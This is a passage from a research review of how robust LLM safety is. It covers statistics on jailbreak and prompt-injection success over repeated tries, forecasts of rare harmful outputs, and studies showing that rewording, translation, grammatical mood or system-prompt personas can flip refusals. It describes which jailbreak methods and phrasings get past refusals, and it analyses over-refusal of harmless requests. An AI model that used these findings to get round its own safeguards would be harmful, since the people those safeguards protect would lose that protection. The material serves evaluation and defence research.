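The drop from the original wording equals the spread here only because the original wording scored best. In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues paraphrased questions for Llama-3.1-70B and found that the drop from the original to the worst paraphrase averaged about zero over six benchmarks. The range from best to worst was still 2.4 points, because some paraphrases raised the score.

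Worst-case measures also depend on how many forms the tester tries. Suppose A and D failed under a fifth wording, while B and C succeeded. The mean would fall from 56% to 55%, but the share that succeeded under every form would fall from 25% to zero. Adding forms can lower that share but never raise it, so it means little unless the number of forms is also given.

The choice of measure can decide which of two models looks better. A second model might succeed on A and B under every wording and always fail on C and D. Its mean would be 50%, below the first model's 56%, and it would score 50% on the canonical prompt, compared with the first model's 75%. But its spread would be zero, and it would succeed under every wording on twice as many items. A company that writes its own prompt and never changes it should prefer the first model, while anyone who expects an attacker to try all four wordings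 should prefer the second.

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, found gaps of this kind in real jailbreak results. They ran the PAIR attack on 100 requests, combining three versions of the attacking model's instructions with one, two or three rounds of revision. Against Mistral-7B, the best of the nine configurations succeeded on 69% of requests, and the average across all nine was 39.7%. With three rounds, the attack succeeded on 88% of requests under at least one of the three versions.

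One proposal is to report the gap between the best and average success rates as a fraction of the best, which is 0.425 here. Much of this gap comes from including runs with fewer rounds, which put the attacker at a disadvantage. When every run had three rounds, the average was 59%, and the fraction would be about 0.14. A second attack, which hides requests in a code, had 36 configurations. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the best configuration succeeded on 17% of requests and the average was 2.7%, but 43% of requests succeeded in at least one configuration.

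### How much of the variation comes from wording

The spread, like the fall in accuracy, is a net figure, so it doesn't show changes to individual items that cancel each other out, as most did for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge.

Romanou and colleagues measure such changes by splitting the variance of the grid into two parts. Let qᵢ be the share of wordings under which item i succeeds, and let μ be the average of the qᵢ. Because every entry is 0 or 1, the whole grid has variance μ(1 − μ) and row i has variance qᵢ(1 − qᵢ).

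1. The item part is the variance between rows, the average of (qᵢ − μ)². This equals the average of qᵢ² minus μ².
2. The surface-form part is the average variance within a row. This equals μ minus the average of qᵢ².
3. When the two are added, the qᵢ² terms cancel and leave μ − μ², which is the total.

The brittleness share is the surface-form part of the variance divided by the total variance. In the grid, the row variances are 0, 0.1875, 0.25 and 0, and their average, 0.109, is the surface-form part. The total variance is 0.5625 × 0.4375 = 0.246, so the brittleness share is 44%. Only about a tenth of the surface-form part comes from some wordings scoring higher than others overall. The rest comes from the effect of a wording differing from item to item, which comparing column totals would not reveal.

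Romanou and colleagues calculate one figure per model by adding up each part over all the benchmarks before dividing. The brittleness share was roughly half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. It was above half on MMLU and GPQA. They suggest that many models now have about equal knowledge of the material in these two benchmarks and differ mainly in how they handle surface form.

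For GPQA, guessing is at least as plausible an explanation. A model that always picked one of four options at random would have a 25% chance of being right on every item. Nearly all its variance would fall within rows, so its brittleness share would be close to 100% even though the wording had no influence. The full formula has a third term for variation between repeated runs of the same prompt, which would capture the variation from random guessing. Estimating that term requires at least two runs per cell, and Brittlebench has one.

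### Repeated tries

An attacker can go far beyond four wordings. Suppose the model fails on each try with probability p, and the tries are independent. It then holds out for k tries with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If the chance of failure, p, is 1% on each independent try, the chance of no failures in 100 tries is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the chance of at least one is about 63%.

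Failures on real requests are rarely independent. In the grid, 7 of the 16 entries (44%) are failures. If failures were independent at that rate, 90% of items would fail at least once in four tries. Only 75% did, because the failures are concentrated in a few rows. Row D has four of the seven failures but counts as only one failed item.

An average failure rate of 1% could mean that the model fails 1% of the time on every request, or that it always fails on one request in a hundred and never on the others. After 100 tries at each request, the share of requests that had failed at least once would be 63% in the first case and 1% in the second. The share after k tries is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ over the requests, where pᵢ is the failure rate for request i. This is never higher than the figure calculated from the average rate. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form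 Sensitivity* (2026) reports that failures can also cluster on particular pairings of request and wording.

Anthropic publishes both rates for prompt injection (attacks by hidden instructions), and the arithmetic is the same as for jailbreaks. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each scenario. The first three rows come from the Fable 5.1 system card, and the last from Anthropic's earlier card for Opus 5. The final column applies the formula for independent tries.

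| Model and setting | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken at least once | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, coding | 9.26% | 31 of 40 (78%) | Almost 100% |
| Fable 5.1, coding, with injection detectors | 2.05% | 18 of 40 (45%) | 98% |
| Sonnet 5, coding | 0.3% | 7 of 40 (18%) | 45% |
| Opus 5, operating a computer | 0.54% | 1 of 14 (7%) | 66% |

All of the successes against Opus 5 came from one scenario, where about 15 of the 200 attempts worked. A slightly smaller share of attempts succeeded against Sonnet 5 in coding than against Opus 5 in computer use, but the attacker succeeded at least once in a larger share of Sonnet's scenarios. The attacker had trained on the test scenarios, so none of these figures estimates how often a real attack would succeed.

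Successes do not always cluster this strongly. The three versions of PAIR that Maple and colleagues ran for three rounds succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of requests. At least one version succeeded on 88% of requests, close to the 93% expected if their successes had been independent.

Estimating a separate failure rate for each request creates the opposite error. A request that has resisted 100 tries gets an estimated rate of zero, which implies that it will resist forever. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. When the number of tries, N, is large, the share of requests still unbroken shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), where α is smaller if more requests have failure rates near zero. If 30% of requests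 are unbroken after 100 tries and α is 0.5, about 9.5% will be unbroken after 1,000. Feng and colleagues write that a small α means rapidly growing risk, but under their formula a small α makes the unbroken share shrink slowly, so risk grows slowly.

The method was tested on 159 harmful requests, with twelve combinations of attack, model and judge. Forecasts for 1,000 tries, made from 100 tries per request, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for separate estimates. The ranking of attacks also changed with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly altering letters and capitals did worse on a single try than a model trained to write attacks, but it was ahead by the 15th try. After 1,000 tries its success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for the trained model.

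*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that attack success over repeated tries follows a fixed power law. It argues that most fits depend on a small set of requests (400 in its own experiments) and that the hardest few determine the end of the curve. Attacks on some of these had still not succeeded after around 10,000 tries, and leaving those requests out of the analysis makes a model look weaker than it is.

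Judging errors can also raise the curve. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), resending requests unchanged appeared to succeed for 100% of them when the only check was for refusal phrases. The figure was 50% with a model judge and 42% in an informal manual review.

### Forecasting rare failures

A developer about to release a model must consider millions of different queries, most of which users will send only once. If the queries are independent draws from one population, the simple formula is correct when it uses the average failure rate, even if some queries are far more dangerous than others. But that average is hard to estimate. If one query in 10,000 always produces a dangerous reply, a test of 100 queries will almost certainly find nothing, but a million queries will produce about 100 such replies.

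Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test query by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refused may still have a probability of one in 10,000, so even a failed jailbreak tells the tester something. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance that at least one produces the behaviour is

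1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The chance of at least one failure across many queries can be high even when each query is very unlikely to cause one. A million independent queries, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failure, have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure.

The forecast extrapolates from the most dangerous queries in the test.

1. Give each query the score −log(−log p), which rises with its elicitation probability p.
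2. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line and extend it to rarer queries, such as the top one in 100,000.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives reasons to expect a straight line in the tail. The line means that −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the top query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴ and the top query in 1,000 has 10⁻³. Then −log p has fallen from 4 to 3, which is three-quarters of its earlier value. Two more tenfold increases would bring it to 2.25 and then about 1.69, so the top query in 10,000 would work about 0.6% of the time and the top query in 100,000 about 2%.

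Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The queries asked Claude models from 2024 for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50 because some missed by far more. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are the worse mistake because they make a model look safer than it is.

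To save computation, most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful reply rather than any harmful reply. A smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole replies and checked them for a telltale keyword. Its predictions of whether the highest probability would exceed one half were correct 75% of the time.

The method also works without an attacker. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts for ordinary assistants, in fields such as sales and medicine, and asked multiple-choice questions that included a bad option, such as seeking more power. Their forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the bad option were off by 0.05 on average. The same measure can therefore be used for rare failures caused by ordinary instructions and for rare successful attacks.

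The forecasts assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same population. An attacker who adapts queries to the model's replies breaks this assumption. The experiments also covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, whereas Jones and colleagues note that deployed models handle billions a day. They expect the line to extend that far but did not test it.

### One kind of scale for four behaviours

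Every score described so far depends on how hard the chosen items are. All models score near 100% on items that are too easy and near zero on items that are too hard. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) proposes Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, which looks for items that a model passes about half the time and uses them to place the model on a scale of difficulty. The paper applies this method to refusing harmful requests, avoiding over-refusal, following instructions with set constraints, and resisting sycophancy, the tendency to give in when a user insists on something false.

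The scale uses the Rasch model, a formula from the theory of testing. Each model has an ability θ and each item a difficulty β, and

probability of passing = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes half the time. One more unit of ability raises this to 73%, and two more units raise it to 88%. Each additional unit multiplies the odds of passing by e, about 2.7, wherever on the scale the model starts.

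Wang and colleagues built items by combining a plain request with features that make it harder, such as a role-play frame, a length limit or a persuasive objection. Nine reference models attempted each item 40 times. The researchers kept an item if at least one model passed it between 20% and 80% of the time, which left 183 to 416 items per category. They then set each item's difficulty from the pass rates. A new model needs to attempt only enough items to estimate its ability. If that ability falls outside the reference models' range, a search program writes new items near the model's level.

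The formula assumes that items have the same order of difficulty for every model, which is only roughly true. For the items found by the search, its predicted pass rates typically differed from the observed rates by 14 to 34 percentage points, depending on the model and category, and chance variation over 40 attempts would explain about 8 of those points. The search found refusal items that one reference model passed about half the time, while the formula predicted 83% on average. This fits the finding by Chang and colleagues that separately trained models fail on different jailbreaks.

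Falcon-H1R-7B, a small reasoning model, had an estimated ability of +3.60 at refusing harmful requests, which fell to +3.28 after the search added harder items. Its estimated ability to avoid over-refusal was −2.20. With abilities of +3.60 and −2.20, the formula predicts that the model would refuse a harmful request of difficulty zero 97% of the time but answer a harmless one of difficulty zero only 10% of the time. Averaging the two abilities is meaningless because of how the scales work. The result, +0.70, would suggest a somewhat better model than most.

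The formula uses only the difference θ − β, so adding five to every ability and every difficulty in a category would not change its predictions. Because the formula doesn't determine where zero lies, Wang and colleagues set it separately in each category so that the abilities of the nine reference models sum to zero. On the refusal scale, zero is therefore those models' average ability to refuse, and on the sycophancy scale it is their average ability to resist pressure. If all nine were poor at one and excellent at the other, the scales would not show it.

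One unit is also a different share of the range in each category. The reference models score from −0.76 to +1.05 on refusal and from −2.44 to +2.18 on sycophancy, so one unit is more than half the distance between the weakest and strongest models on refusal and about a fifth on sycophancy. A simple sum would give more weight to the categories in which models differ most, whether or not those are the most important.

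Wang and colleagues fit the categories separately and leave a common scale to future work, citing earlier evidence that a combined fit can blur what a test measures. Even if a combined fit succeeded, pass rates would not show how to add refusal to over-refusal. Someone would still have to decide how many harmless requests a model may wrongly refuse for each additional harmful one it refuses.

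## Ordinary changes of wording and context that alter refusals

Some researchers now apply the methods of prompt-sensitivity research to refusals. They prepare a few ordinary versions of a harmful request, for example by translating it or turning a command into a question, and check whether the model refuses them all. Unlike jailbreak attackers, they fix the wordings in advance, so they measure how consistently a model refuses when nobody is searching for a wording that gets past the refusal.

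### One request in five versions

In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Yongxi Zhou and colleagues tested five models on 370 harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, adding four new versions of each request. One was translated by software into a distant language, such as Japanese or Finnish, and back into English. Another was a Chinese translation, and a third was an English sentence with its noun phrases in Chinese. For the last, a language model rephrased the request as an indirect question. All five models received the same texts. In many earlier studies, the model under test had to do the translating or rephrasing itself, so the results mixed its skill at that task with its safety.

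A Claude model judged whether each reply contained usable harmful content, and its judgments closely matched a human annotator's on a sample of 185 replies. The percentages in the table are of the 370 harmful requests, except in the last column, where they are of 250 harmless ones.

| Model | Harmful reply, original wording | Harmful reply, worst single version | Harmful reply, any of the five | Safe originally, harmful in another version | Harmless request answered originally, refused in another version |
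|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 13.5 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 12.4 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 15.1 | 20.5 | 5.4 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.9 | 27.8 | 13.0 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 25.1 | 6.2 | 18.0 |

No version was the most dangerous for every model. Zhou and colleagues compared a new version with the original wording 20 times and found a statistically reliable difference in six of the comparisons. Harmful replies increased in only one of those six, for GPT-4o-mini with the Chinese translation. Few requests changed in any one comparison, so the tests could easily have missed smaller effects.

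However, different requests failed in different versions. The share that failed in at least one of the five versions was 3.3 to 12.9 percentage points higher than the share that failed in the worst single version. Zhou and colleagues report that the confidence intervals for this gap exclude zero, which is close to guaranteed because the count over all five versions can never be lower than the count for one of them. A better check would be to try the same wording five times and see whether as many requests fail.

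They ran this check on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always chooses the most probable next word. Small irregularities in computation still changed the text of 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeated replies, but neither model went from a safe reply to a harmful one on any request, so the new failures in these two models came from the wording.

The five versions also tended to fail on the same requests. If they had failed independently at their observed rates, between 26% and 58% of requests would have failed at least once, depending on the model, but only 12% to 28% did. Some requests are presumably easier to get answered in any wording, and the same translation software helped produce three of the four new versions. On average, testing a single version found 53% of the requests that failed in any of the five, and testing three found 85%. With more varied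 wordings, it might take more versions to find the same share.

Rewording also caused wrongful refusals. Zhou and colleagues put 250 safe questions from XSTest through the same process, and for 6% to 18% of them, models answered the original but refused at least one reworded version. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 did this more often than they gave new harmful replies, though the two sets of questions cover different topics, so the rates are only roughly comparable.

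Fewer refusals didn't always mean more harmful replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 71.4% of the original requests and 58.6% of the Chinese translations, yet its rate of harmful replies fell from 14.9% to 7.8%. Many of its replies to the translations neither refused nor gave usable help. The judge found the harmful intent intact in 82.4% of the indirect questions, compared with 92% to 94% for the other versions. Excluding the versions with altered intent barely changed the totals.

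### Repeating the same wording

Repeating a request does change some outcomes for other models and at higher temperatures. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Depending on the model, between 4.9% and 12.0% of requests received more than one label at temperature 0, and between 12.6% and 23.6% did at temperature 1.

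These figures include changes from a refusal to a partial answer, which Zhou and colleagues would count only if the answer was usable. They also include some errors by the judge. For Qwen2.5-7B at temperature 0, the judge's inconsistency explains at least 9 of the 81 changes. Even so, we can't generalize from two commercial models that showed no change.

Larsen found that replies varied most where the right behaviour is least clear. For 89% of requests involving copyrighted text, fewer than 16 of the 20 replies had the same label. This was true of 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

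With enough tries, even very rare failures appear. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent each of 313 undisguised harmful requests 10,000 times at temperature 1. For Llama-3.1-8B, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful reply on a single try at temperature 0, and 74.0% got at least one over the 10,000 tries. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The higher figures may be inflated, because even rare judging errors add false successes over so many tries. But the manual review in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* still found successes on about 42% of repeated requests, which suggests that much of the effect is real.

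Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewrites of a request could change the probability of a harmful reply at least a hundredfold. Researchers who compare wordings over several tries therefore have to try the original wording the same number of times, or they will mistake the effect of repetition for an effect of wording.

### Commands, questions and statements

In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) tested how the grammatical form of a request affects refusals. They took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, all phrased as commands, and had a language model rewrite each in seven other forms, including questions in different tenses and plain statements. To use a harmless example, "Explain how bread rises" might become "How does bread rise?" They sent every version ten times to each of 16 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and counted an attack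 as successful if any of the ten replies was both compliant and harmful.

The most damaging form had a higher success rate than commands in every model, by between 15 points for Tulu-3-70B and 71 points for Apertus-8B. In three families, the larger of the two models tested had the bigger increase. The effect was greater with ten tries. In Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model tested separately, the increase was 60 points over ten tries and 24 points with a single reply at temperature 0.

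The same grammatical form was the worst for all 16 models, but Zhou and colleagues found no version that was worst for all five of theirs. The two studies tested different changes. Translation mostly leaves a command as a command, so only Zhou and colleagues' indirect questions changed the grammar in a comparable way. Those questions lowered harmful replies from DeepSeek-V3 and both Gemini models, perhaps because some of the questions had lost their harmful intent, or because these models are larger and more carefully trained. The vulnerability in open models may not extend to commercial ones.

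One possible explanation is that models fail to notice harm in unfamiliar grammar. To test this, Klerings and colleagues averaged the models' internal states for harmful commands and for harmless commands that sound similar, then classified new requests by which average was closer. The method was right about 70% of the time for commands. Guessing would score 50%, so the signal of harm was rather weak, but the method was about as accurate for the other grammatical forms.

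Klerings and colleagues then looked for what prevented the refusal. Earlier research had found that refusal in several models depends on a single direction in the internal state. The further the state lies in that direction, the more likely the model is to refuse. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal state into thousands of simpler components called features, to search Gemma-2-2B for features that push the state in that direction. One of these features responded mainly to imperative verbs.

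The causal test changed this feature without changing the request. Gemma-2-2B had given harmful replies to 97 rewritten requests. With the feature turned up, it refused all 97, while turning up randomly chosen features by the same amount led to refusals only 18% of the time. Turning the feature down while the model read harmful commands removed the refusal in 23% of cases, but only 8% led to a harmful reply.

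The perfect score is less surprising given that Klerings and colleagues chose both the feature and how much to amplify it for their effect on the refusal signal, but did not select the random features this way. The test does show that a feature linked to grammar can influence refusal. That feature cannot cause refusal on its own, though, because three models they checked almost never refused everyday commands. Refusal seems to require some sign of harm, and phrasing a request as a command makes that sign more likely to trigger refusal.

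Commands are also the most common kind of user message in these models' training data. In three open instruction and safety training datasets, between 59% and 87% of user messages ended in a command, depending on the dataset and the training stage. The safety examples for two of the models were more balanced, but both models still had the weakness, which Klerings and colleagues attribute to the rest of the training data.

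To test the explanation, they trained three versions of Llama-3.1-8B on a sample of instruction data. One had no safety examples, one had safety examples phrased only as commands, and one had safety examples in all eight forms.

| Success rate within ten tries | No safety examples | Commands only | All eight forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Most damaging other form under commands-only training | 90% | 85% | 8% |
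| Average of all eight forms | 66% | 41% | 12% |

Safety training on commands had almost no effect on the success rate of the most damaging form, while varied training cut that rate from 85% to 8%. After varied training, commands became the most damaging form, at 23%, so the worst-case rate fell from 85% to 23%. Klerings and colleagues instead describe the drop from 85% to 8% as the fall in the worst case. They suggest that commands did worse because there were fewer safety examples in that form, while the other training data still taught the model to obey commands.

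Scores on mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following stayed about the same. The comparison did not measure over-refusal, so part of the gain could come from the model refusing more requests of every kind. The same language model wrote both the training examples and the test questions, in the same eight forms, so it is unknown whether varied grammar in training would help the trained model with a form absent from its training. In a similar case, Jia and Liang's reading system learned to handle the distractors in its training data but failed when they were placed elsewhere in the text.

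### Changing only the system prompt

Companies that build on a language model usually add a system prompt, for instance to make it act as a tutor. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, tested whether such a prompt changes the effect of a jailbreak attack. They ran three existing attacks against seven open models in their default state, then sent the resulting attack texts to the same models with one of five system prompts added. Each system prompt described a personality, such as agreeable or conscientious, and did not mention safety.

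The personalities in Park and colleagues' system prompts changed how well attacks worked. With an attack called LAA, the success rate on Llama-2-7B was 2% by default and 58% with one of the personalities. With another attack, AutoDAN, the rate on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% to 2%. When the harmful requests were sent without an attack, the success rate was zero for every model under every system prompt.

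In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality raised the success rate, but this count overstates how general the effect is. Each rate comes from 50 requests, so one request changes it by two percentage points, and the highest of five such rates will often exceed the default by chance. The rise was ten points or more in only seven combinations.

The most extreme case, Llama-2-7B, did not recur when Park and colleagues repeated the LAA test with two further sets of 100 requests. The attack's success rate on that model was 0% by default and with every personality. These tests used a cruder judge that looks for refusal phrases, but this probably doesn't explain the 0% rates, because in their comparison with human labels it was far more likely to report false successes than the judge in the main test. The rate for Llama-2-13B did vary again. On one of the sets it was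 27% by default and between 7% and 50% with the personalities.

The wording of the system prompt mattered as well as its content. Park and colleagues wrote ten paraphrases of each personality description and tested them on Llama-2-13B under LAA. The five personalities kept the same order on average, and the choice of personality explained about 74% of the variation between prompts. But attack success rates averaged 6 to 17 points higher with the paraphrases than with the originals. The original description of an agreeable assistant lowered the success rate from 14% to 6%, while its paraphrases averaged 18.4%, so agreeableness would have seemed to protect the model in a test of the original alone.

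Park and colleagues also tried 15 role descriptions that users had shared online, such as resume editor and data analyst. On Llama-2-13B, these descriptions changed the rate from 14% to between 4% and 64%. On Llama-2-7B, all 15 raised it from the default of 2% to between 10% and 86%. Both models date from 2023, and the rate may vary less in newer ones. Still, a practical lesson for companies, and an easy one to follow, is to test a model's resistance to attacks with the system prompt it will have in use.

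### Near-identical harmless requests

Most tests of over-refusal treat each harmless request separately and count how many a model refuses. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) examined whether a model that refuses a harmless request accepts others that mean nearly the same. They built ParaGuard, a set of about 10,000 prompts made up of harmless requests that sound risky and paraphrases of those requests.

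For each refused prompt, they found the five most similar accepted prompts and scored how differently the model processed the refused prompt and the accepted ones. The score combines differences in the model's internal representation of the words, in the probabilities it assigns to them, and in how predictable the whole text is to the model. They call a refusal confused if its score is at least 0.75. The table shows six of the nine models.

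| Model | Prompts refused | Average score | Refusals scoring at least 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.1% |
| o3 | 8.2% | 0.743 | 29.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.3% | 0.754 | 41.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 0.737 | 40.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.670 | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.8% | 0.695 | 6.1% |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused the same share of prompts, but 41% of Mistral's refusals counted as confused and almost none of Qwen's did. Anonto and colleagues conclude that Qwen refuses more consistently. However, the 0.75 threshold for classifying refusals exaggerates the difference. The models' average scores all lie between 0.67 and 0.76, and individual scores vary little around those averages, so a small difference in the average can move a large share of refusals across the threshold.

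A high score also may not mean inconsistency. The paraphrases only had to pass a loose test of similarity, so a model that processes two prompts very differently may have detected a real difference between them. The procedure also labels a reply as a refusal if it contains words such as "sorry" or "cannot", which can appear in helpful answers. A simpler measure would be the share of paraphrase groups in which a model answers some prompts and refuses others, but Anonto and colleagues do not report it. The harmless questions in Zhou and colleagues' study are fewer, but they give clearer evidence that rewording can turn an answer into a refusal.

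### A shared cause or a shared symptom

The same cause could explain why a model answers a harmful request in one wording and refuses a harmless request in another. The most direct evidence comes from *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026), which studied how single words affect refusal in eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Adding one word associated with harm, but unrelated to the request, raised the refusal rate on harmful requests by 10 to 49 percentage points. In harmless requests that a model had refused, replacing one word with a synonym lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 points, while replacing a neutral word changed it by at most 2.

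Among harmful requests where a suitable synonym existed, a similar replacement lowered refusals by 8 to 23 points. The replies became only slightly more harmful, so the models often gave no useful help even when they stopped refusing.

Zhang and colleagues then compared each model's internal state after a harm-related word with its state after a neutral word of similar length, across 96 prompts and 24 pairs of words. Most of the harm-related words shifted the state in a similar direction. Adding the average shift to requests with no added word raised refusals by 4 to 39 points. Subtracting it from requests with an added word removed 41% to 92% of the increase the word had caused. Random shifts of the same size changed refusals by at most 2 points.

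In these models, one internal signal affects refusals of both harmless and harmful requests, but this does not explain where the sensitivity comes from. A change of grammar and a new system prompt could act on the same signal for different reasons, since anything that alters refusals must act through whatever determines them. In one model, Llama-2-13B, Park and colleagues found that internal states under different system prompts were also associated with the success of the LAA attack, but they did not test whether the states caused it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether safety training creates the signal they found.

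Other studies trace this sensitivity to training. In the grammar study, training on more varied safety examples made refusals more consistent. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that models trained on responses with a fixed opening phrase wrongly refused more harmless requests than models trained only on explanations. This happened even when the phrase was unrelated to safety, which suggests that repetition in the training data makes a model more likely to link refusal to particular keywords.

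In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) connect refusals with ordinary accuracy. They trained the open model OLMo-2 on facts in which each subject area always came with its own sentence pattern. The 13-billion-parameter version then completed 94% of facts correctly in the familiar pattern and 40% in a pattern from another area. When they kept the familiar pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, the model still gave the original answer 93% of the time, because it had learned to rely on the pattern over the meaning.

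In a separate test, Shaib and colleagues added sentence patterns from unrelated training tasks to 1,000 harmful requests. The 7-billion-parameter version refused 40% of the plain requests and between 2.5% and 78.5% of those with added patterns. The same kind of shortcut could plausibly cause both wrong answers and wrong refusal decisions, but this link is an inference, because the two tests used different patterns and the refusal test did not control what the model had learned.

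The studies may instead have only the changed refusals in common. A model may be almost equally likely to refuse or answer many requests, so that a new word, a different system prompt or another try is enough to change the outcome. Larsen's results for copyright fit this explanation, as do those of Zhou and colleagues, in which refusals changed in both directions and no version was consistently the worst.

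Indecision alone would not explain why one grammatical form was the most damaging for all 16 models. It also would not explain a finding by Zhang and colleagues, who ranked tens of thousands of words by how strongly they pushed each model toward refusal. Sixty words came in the top 1% for all eight models. In Gemma-2-2B, commands and statements produced the most refusals, both for harmful requests and for harmless ones that sound harmful, as one would expect if grammar affects a model's general readiness to refuse.

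The evidence suggests that these effects share a kind of cause, in which models learn misleading cues from overly uniform training examples, and that the cues matter most for borderline requests. The cues seem to be separate, so training that removes one may leave the others. The system-prompt results are the hardest to explain this way, because no personality led to any success without an attack, and Park and colleagues did not trace the personalities' influence on attacks to anything in the training data.

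## Whether robustness of one kind predicts or improves another

If the same misleading cues cause several kinds of failure, models that are robust in one way should tend to be robust in others, and training that fixes one failure should reduce the rest. Comparing many models can support the first claim, but two robustness scores can rise together across models even when they have no common cause inside any model. For example, a developer with a large budget can pay for both better training data and more safety testing. Testing the second claim requires training a model to fix one failure and measuring whether the others change.

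### Scores across many models

*aiXamine* scores 121 models from 0 to 100 on 46 tests, arranged in nine groups. Three of the groups concern robustness. One measures accuracy on altered language tasks, using AdvGLUE and its successor. Another measures how well a model classifies the sentiment of texts rewritten in unfamiliar styles, such as Shakespearean or biblical English, or damaged by typos and stray spaces. The third measures how often a model resists three kinds of jailbreak attack.

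Across models, the scores for altered language tasks and unfamiliar styles had a correlation of 0.75, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.83. The correlation partly reflects skill at the tasks themselves, because both scores measure accuracy on altered text rather than the drop from the original accuracy, and both groups include sentiment classification. A model that is good at sentiment classification will do well in both even if the alterations lower its accuracy by several points.

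The link with jailbreaks is weaker. In the published scores for 42 of the models, the correlation between altered language tasks and jailbreaks is about 0.40. It falls to about 0.31 without the seven distilled models (models trained on the output of a stronger one), and the remaining 35 are too few to rule out a correlation of zero. For the same 35, the correlation between altered tasks and unfamiliar styles is 0.77.

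| Model | Altered language tasks | Unfamiliar styles | Jailbreaks | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.2 | 91.6 | 70.3 | 94.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71.6 | 89.5 | 90.2 | 87.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67.6 | 88.6 | 47.8 | 94.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 65.1 | 82.4 | 98.6 | 78.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.6 | 88.1 | 98.5 | 82.3 |

A high score in the last column means the model seldom refused harmless requests. Across all the models, this score had a correlation of −0.39 with jailbreak resistance, so a model's jailbreak score predicts its over-refusal at least as well as it predicts its handling of altered questions.

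Even the jailbreak score combines very different results. GPT-4o resisted 84% of the attacks in one test and 65% of those that hid the request in a cipher, but only 5% of those from PAIR. Within one jailbreak test, the gap between a model's best and worst categories averaged 47 points, compared with 13.6 points for unfamiliar styles.

### A distilled model that scored 2.6

*aiXamine* compares Llama-3.1-8B with a version of it distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In the distilled version, the score for altered language tasks fell from 56.9 to 2.6 and the score for unfamiliar styles fell from 79.4 to 10.0, while jailbreak resistance fell only from 55.4 to 43.9.

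The proposed explanation is entropy collapse, in which a student model trained only on its teacher's text learns to give nearly all the probability to one continuation, so that a small change in the input can produce a very different output. As evidence, the study compared internal states on 50 altered prompts. The distilled model's states had an average similarity of 0.09 to those of the original Llama, where 1 means they point in the same direction, compared with 0.83 for another distillation method. This shows that the R1 training changed the model's internal states a great deal, but not that its predictions had become too concentrated on one continuation.

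A version of Qwen3-8B distilled from R1 scored 65.6 on altered language tasks, so this kind of distillation doesn't always cause a collapse. The tasks have only two or three possible answers, so guessing would score far more than the distilled Llama's 2.6. Most of that model's replies probably contained no answer the scoring program could recognise. If so, much of the fall was due to format errors, which also distort tests of instruction wording.

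### Do more capable models resist jailbreaks better?

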